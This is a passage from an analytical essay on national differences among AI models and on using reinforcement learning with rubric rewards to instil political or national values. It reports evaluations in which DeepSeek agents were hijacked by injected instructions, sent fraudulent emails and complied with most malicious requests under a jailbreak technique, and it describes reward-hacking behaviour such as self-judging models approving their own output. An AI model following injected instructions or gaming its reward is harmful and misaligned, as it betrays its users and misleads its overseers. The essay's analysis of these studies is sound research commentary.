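The full test of DeepSeek's R1 had 50 coding tasks, each worded 121 ways and run five times per wording, for 30,250 prompts, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. HEAL Security reports that 19% of the programs were vulnerable when the prompts contained no trigger words. The rate was 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even after planning a working answer in its written reasoning.

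The refusals are easy to attribute to political training, but the cause of the insecure code is less certain. The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about 43%. Each wording produced 250 programs (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% is 68 insecure programs. If the 19% also comes from 250 programs, the difference is a little more than two standard errors. With 120 such comparisons, chance alone could produce one or two rises as large. This estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic, because using the same tasks with every wording makes the comparison more precise. A consistent rise across many sensitive terms would be much stronger evidence than one high figure. According to The Hacker News (2025), CrowdStrike described the effect as a long-term average and cautioned that the trigger words do not produce insecure code every time.

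CrowdStrike considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. As quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, it suggests that training in party values may have taught R1 unintended associations with words such as "Falun Gong". Those associations could have affected its code. This would resemble Snowdon, where an edit aimed at Chinese politics also changed how the model handled invented facts. But R1 could instead have picked up the associations from its pre-training text. Repeating the test on R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to answer sensitive questions, would help distinguish these explanations. If the extra flaws became rarer, political training would be the more likely cause.

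An earlier CrowdStrike experiment found a similar pattern. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) reports that the code had more flaws, or the model refused to write it, depending on the intended user's political or regional identity. The earlier result makes it less likely that the finding is accidental, but it comes from the same company, so it is not an independent replication. For now, the finding is a serious warning about one model from early 2025 and weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

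### Resistance to attack

CAISI found larger differences in behaviour that has no obvious connection to politics. In its 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran harmful software in a simulated environment. When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

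These are differences in disposition, which should not exist if shared training had made the models alike. But they do not closely follow national borders. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks in CAISI's 2026 tests succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept improving the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The American models in those tests also had their developers' extra safeguards switched on, so CAISI was partly comparing finished products rather than the models alone.

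NVIDIA trains this kind of resistance with a reward that a program can check. A gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals could therefore come from which tasks each lab used in reinforcement learning. If so, RLVR can create differences between models as well as remove them, and those differences would depend mostly on each company's priorities.

### Why finished models cannot show the cause

A model's country of origin predicts fairly well how it answers questions about its home government's record, territory and legitimacy, especially in the national language, but is a poor guide to its views on divorce or cheating in an exam. Resistance to attack seems to depend more on the company that made the model than on the country. These comparisons don't show what caused the patterns.

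Suppose a Chinese model and an American one both rate the acceptability of divorce at 7 out of 10. Their base models may both have given that rating because they learned from much the same English text, and RLVR and the other later training stages preserved it. Or the base models may have given ratings of 3 and 8, and RLVR made their values converge. A survey of the finished models can't distinguish between these two cases, even with more questions or more models, because the finished models are identical in both.

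The 60-point political gap between GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also have arisen at almost any stage of training. Chinese text alone is unlikely to explain it, since Chinese companies can all draw on the same Chinese internet. But the gap does not show which of the companies' choices mattered.

Even a model's nationality can be uncertain. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, distilled from the first, answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Counting the second model as Chinese would make Chinese models look more varied, while counting it by the country of whoever distilled it would hide that much of its training came from a Chinese model.

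Researchers could separate these explanations if a Chinese lab published a copy of its model from each training stage, as OLMo 3's developers did. Testing those copies in both languages would show whether the American lean on personal ethics was already in the base model, and at which stage the official answers about Taiwan appeared.

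## Can reinforcement learning be made to reward national values?

A program can check an answer about history or territory as easily as one about prime numbers, as long as someone supplies an official answer. The verifiable reward then favors the position of whoever wrote that answer. If labs can train on such answers, any limit on the divergence between national models depends on what labs choose to reward.

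### One question and two answer keys

Japan and China both claim a group of uninhabited islands in the East China Sea, which Japan calls the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu. Suppose a Japanese lab and a Chinese lab start from the same model and ask it which country the islands belong to. Both labs require a one-word answer and use the same program to compare it with an official key. Five of the model's eight rollouts end in "Japan" and three in "China". Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

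| Official answer | Each "Japan" rollout | Each "China" rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 | 0 − 0.625 = −0.625 |
| China | 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 | 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 |

The two updates are exact opposites, although the labs share the model, the question, the algorithm and the checking program. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models in much the same way, using GRPO to reward answers that matched a chosen group's survey responses.

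An answer key has two weaknesses. First, it can strengthen only an answer the model already gives. If the model gives the official answer only 1% of the time, just 8% of groups of eight sampled answers will contain it even once, and the rest will provide no training signal. A lab would probably have to teach the official answer with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, then use reinforcement learning to make it reliable.

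Second, the program checks only the final word. The model could learn a list of official answers and behave as before on every question outside the list. To reward a value such as respect for elders across many situations, a lab needs a way to score open-ended answers.

### Scoring open-ended answers

Early reward models learned from people's choices between answers to give each answer a single score. A generative reward model first writes an analysis, such as a critique or a list of criteria, and then gives its verdict, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. The verdict is not always based on the written analysis. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that without explicit constraints these models often invent criticisms to justify a biased decision.

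Many developers therefore give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rubrics as a middle ground between rigid program checks and a single overall judgement, and lists healthcare and scientific reasoning among their uses.

The simplest rubric reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that requires the answer to have exactly three bullet points, name Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these criteria scores 2/3. Training on such rewards, with a language model as the judge, raised scores on the instruction-following test IFEval by up to 11.1 points. A lab could replace the requirement to name Paris with a requirement to say that the islands are Japanese, without changing the rest of the procedure.

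### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5

Two leading Chinese labs already use generative reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that DeepSeek has dropped reward models that output only a number and now uses rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify. The model in training also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this requires very few human annotations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the company had already used a model to assess its own open-ended answers, with repeated votes to make the verdicts more reliable.

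DeepSeek also changed how it combines skills. For V4, the company replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-V3.2 with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models, each trained by SFT and then GRPO on its own domain. The final model, the student, writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities by minimising

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

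where wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to specialist i.

This design weakens the last step of the argument, that more reinforcement learning strengthens what national models have in common. A lab could train one specialist model on national values and another on mathematics, and training the mathematics specialist for longer would not change the values specialist. The two would affect each other only when the lab merges them, and the lab decides how much weight each one gets.

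Suppose a values specialist gives the official answer about the islands 95% of the time and a chat specialist gives it 20% of the time. If both teach the student on that question, the loss is lowest when the student's odds are the weighted geometric mean of theirs:

- with equal weights, the student gives the official answer 69% of the time
- with three times as much weight on the values specialist, 87%
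- with the values specialist alone, 95%

The last case is probably the closest to DeepSeek's method, because DeepSeek intends the student to learn from whichever specialist suits the task. But DeepSeek mentions no political or national criterion in its account of this training, and its example specialists are for mathematics and coding.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models that score answers by Moonshot's "internal value criteria". The values it lists are product qualities: helpfulness, readiness to respond, relevance, a suitable level of detail, attractive output and strict instruction following. These models add finer distinctions to the program-checked rewards for chat, coding and search agents. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the model cannot easily exploit any one of them.

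A French or American company would want much the same qualities. SK Telecom's human-preference judge rewards similar ones, although the company's identity rubrics are specific to its own model. Rubric rewards could make national models diverge, but the published examples mostly reward what customers everywhere like, so for now they may well be making models more alike.

### Experiments with moral and political rewards

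Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft Research have tested whether RLVR methods work on moral questions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with rubrics written by people. One part covers everyday dilemmas, and the other tests reasoning within a stated ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. Some criteria have positive weights and others negative ones. The reward is

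reward = (positive weight met / total positive weight) − (negative weight triggered / total negative weight)

The same formula could express different national values. Suppose a worker asks what to do about an employer's tax fraud, and the model recommends going straight to the authorities while considering the effect on colleagues. Two countries might score this answer as follows:

- Country A gives 3 points for recommending a report to the authorities, 1 for considering colleagues and −2 for recommending silence. The answer scores 4/4 − 0/2 = 1.
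- Country B gives 3 points for recommending a private talk with the employer first, 1 for considering colleagues and −2 for going straight to the authorities. The answer scores 1/4 − 2/2 = −0.75.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models with several algorithms. The table shows the results for GRPO and DAPO, a variant that changes the clipping rule and prompt sampling. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

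| Model | Part of MoReBench | Before training | After GRPO | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Everyday dilemmas | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Everyday dilemmas | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ethical theories | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ethical theories | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Standard reinforcement learning works on this kind of reward. DAPO did better than the algorithm the researchers tried for preserving a variety of good answers, although they had expected moral questions to need that kind of algorithm. In the cases they mapped, high-scoring moral answers were more alike than high-scoring mathematics solutions. If that holds more widely, two countries with different rubrics could each train a model towards a narrow set of answers.

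MoReBench mostly rewards careful reasoning and accepts more than one conclusion, so the study does not show that RLVR can instil a particular moral position. The judge is also a weak point. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, and it agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on everyday dilemmas but only 69% on ethical theories. Some of the gains on ethical theories may come from learning the judge's mistakes.

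Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, directly trained models towards political positions. They had a Claude model turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items. One item scores how well an answer argues for liberal positions, and another scores how well it argues for conservative ones. The experiments used 89 of the items.

The researchers then worked with three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of candidate answers on every item and ranked them by how well they fitted the constitution. From these rankings, the researchers estimated a weight for each item, which gave a baseline reward, r₀. They changed the political lean by hand:

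new reward = r₀ + (β/2) · σ · (conservative score − liberal score)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the baseline reward, and β sets the direction and strength of the lean. Suppose σ is 1 and there are two candidates:

- The first has a baseline reward of 2.0, a liberal score of 3 and a conservative score of 1.
- The second has a baseline reward of 1.5, a liberal score of 1 and a conservative score of 3.

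The first candidate wins by 2.0 to 1.5 when β is zero, but the second wins by 2.5 to 1.0 when β is 1. The researchers selected the winning answer to each of 1,000 political questions, then trained the model on these answers with SFT, along with examples for other purposes.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the trained models' new answers from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). All three models became more conservative as β rose, including on seven subjects left out of training, such as abortion, guns and climate. Gaebler and colleagues compared the effect sizes with the spread among existing open and closed models. Changing β moved their models across a comparable range, and the Gemma and Qwen versions reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

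Changing the models' political lean had little effect on how harmful their answers were. This is good evidence that a written document can become an adjustable political reward, although the experiment covered only the American left–right divide.

But Gaebler and colleagues used the reward to choose among prepared answers, many of them from models prompted to argue one side strongly. In reinforcement learning, a model must produce such answers itself and has many chances to exploit the judge. If a rubric rewards concern for social harmony, for example, the model might learn to add a sentence about harmony to every answer. The closest test using reinforcement learning is the study by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, in which cultural preferences spread to subjects outside the training questions.

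### Rewards for the language of reasoning

Some reasoning training already includes a small element that a country could adapt. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes a language-consistency reward, which the company introduced because an earlier model had mixed languages in its reasoning. The reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, and DeepSeek added it to the reward for a correct answer. A correct solution would earn 1.9 if 90% of those words were in the target language, but 1.4 if only 40% were. DeepSeek found that the reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

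The French company Mistral used a similar reward for Magistral in 2025. The model received a bonus of 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language, and Mistral translated some of its English problems into other languages, including French. Both companies' rewards depend on the language of the user's prompt, so neither favours a particular national language. A sovereign developer could instead reward reasoning in Korean or Hindi, whatever the language of the question.

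Such a reward might affect more than style. Haslett and colleagues found that the language of a survey question influenced models' moral answers more than the developer's country did, although the effect was small. Reasoning in the national language might have a similar effect, but their result is only weak evidence for this because it concerns the language of the question.

A habit a model learns on mathematics can carry over to other tasks. Moonshot trained an earlier Kimi model to reason more briefly on mathematics and code, and its answers to science and general-knowledge questions also became shorter. A language habit could spread the same way.

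### The judge's own values

A country that writes its own rubric still needs a model to apply it, and that model has values of its own. To measure these inherited values, Christian and colleagues gave their ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary. They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever.

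They then compared the rankings of 263 words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "friends". The preferences of reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

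The researchers also trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to offset the gap. When the researchers also tested Alibaba's Qwen, the gap between it and the other two remained even after 100,000 pairs. A small national programme might collect far fewer pairs than that.

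This is an obstacle, but it does not necessarily pull every country towards the same values. Llama and Gemma differ even though both are American, and Qwen leans towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. A national judge would inherit the leanings of its base model, so countries would converge mainly if they built their judges on the same model. Christian and colleagues also tested reward models that output only a number, mostly on one-word answers. A generative judge with a detailed rubric may be less affected by its base model's leanings.

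Experiments by Gaebler and colleagues give mixed evidence on that point. The researchers added gender stereotypes to preference data about job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. But when Gemma was given the full constitution and asked to rank answers, it favoured sycophantic ones, which the constitution discourages. The researchers noticed this because sycophancy was a separate rubric item with a visible weight, and they could then correct it. A national developer could correct an unwanted preference in the same way, but only if its rubric included an item for it.

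Developers can also import other models' standards when they train the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained on the verdicts of several frontier models, with the median verdict on each criterion treated as correct. If three models score an answer 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 on a criterion, the judge learns to give it 0.8. A national view that only one of the three models shares would therefore have no influence. The judge itself learns through RLVR, because a program can compare its scores with the stored medians. This reward is fully verifiable, but it teaches the judge the standards that existing models share.

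A lab can avoid a foreign judge by using its own model, as DeepSeek does. But when Dash and colleagues tried a simple version of self-judging, the model learned to approve almost everything it wrote, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They reduced the problem by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for approving too much. For national values, people who know the country would have to supply or check some of those labels.

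Later training can also bring in outside influences. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, three of which went through supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, on data mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. If a country added such a stage after rewarding its national values, the examples from other models could weaken those values.

### Costs and incentives

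The computation for a values stage would be cheap for a large lab. Suppose the lab trains on 10,000 prompts about national values, with 16 rollouts of 500 tokens for each. A judge as large as the model reads every rollout and writes 2,000 tokens of assessment. If N is the number of parameters used for each token and there is no reference copy, the approximate number of calculations is:

- training: 8N × 80 million tokens = 640 million × N
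- judging: 2N × 400 million tokens = 800 million × N

DeepSeek pre-trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 198 trillion × N calculations. The values stage would need less than 0.001% of that. Even if the judge assessed 20 criteria in separate passes, the total would stay below 0.01%.

Judging costs are a much bigger problem for small teams. Zhang and colleagues trained their own judge because GPT-5 would have been too expensive for so many rollouts. In the study by Gaebler and colleagues, grading for Gemma alone took about 2.35 million item scores.

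The loss of capability also seems modest, though the evidence comes from small models. Gaebler and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed broadly stable. On IFEval, the steered Gemma models generally scored above the original, while the Qwen and GPT-OSS models scored below theirs. These losses did not depend consistently on the political direction of the steering, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused them.

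Deciding what to reward is the harder problem. A rubric on family duty or free speech needs explicit weights, and people within a country disagree about what those should be. A model can turn a constitution into hundreds of criteria, as Claude did for Gaebler and colleagues, but it cannot settle whose values should count.

A company that sells its model worldwide has little commercial reason to pay for training that rewards national values, since a model that favors one government's position could put off customers elsewhere. Governments that fund domestic models have a clearer motive, and China's rules give companies a legal one. But SFT or an output filter may satisfy those rules more easily. Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive when a government wants a model to apply a value in situations that nobody wrote examples for, such as long agentic tasks.

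No government or lab is publicly known to use reinforcement learning at scale to reward national political positions. This is only weak evidence that none does, because companies have little to gain from publishing their political criteria.
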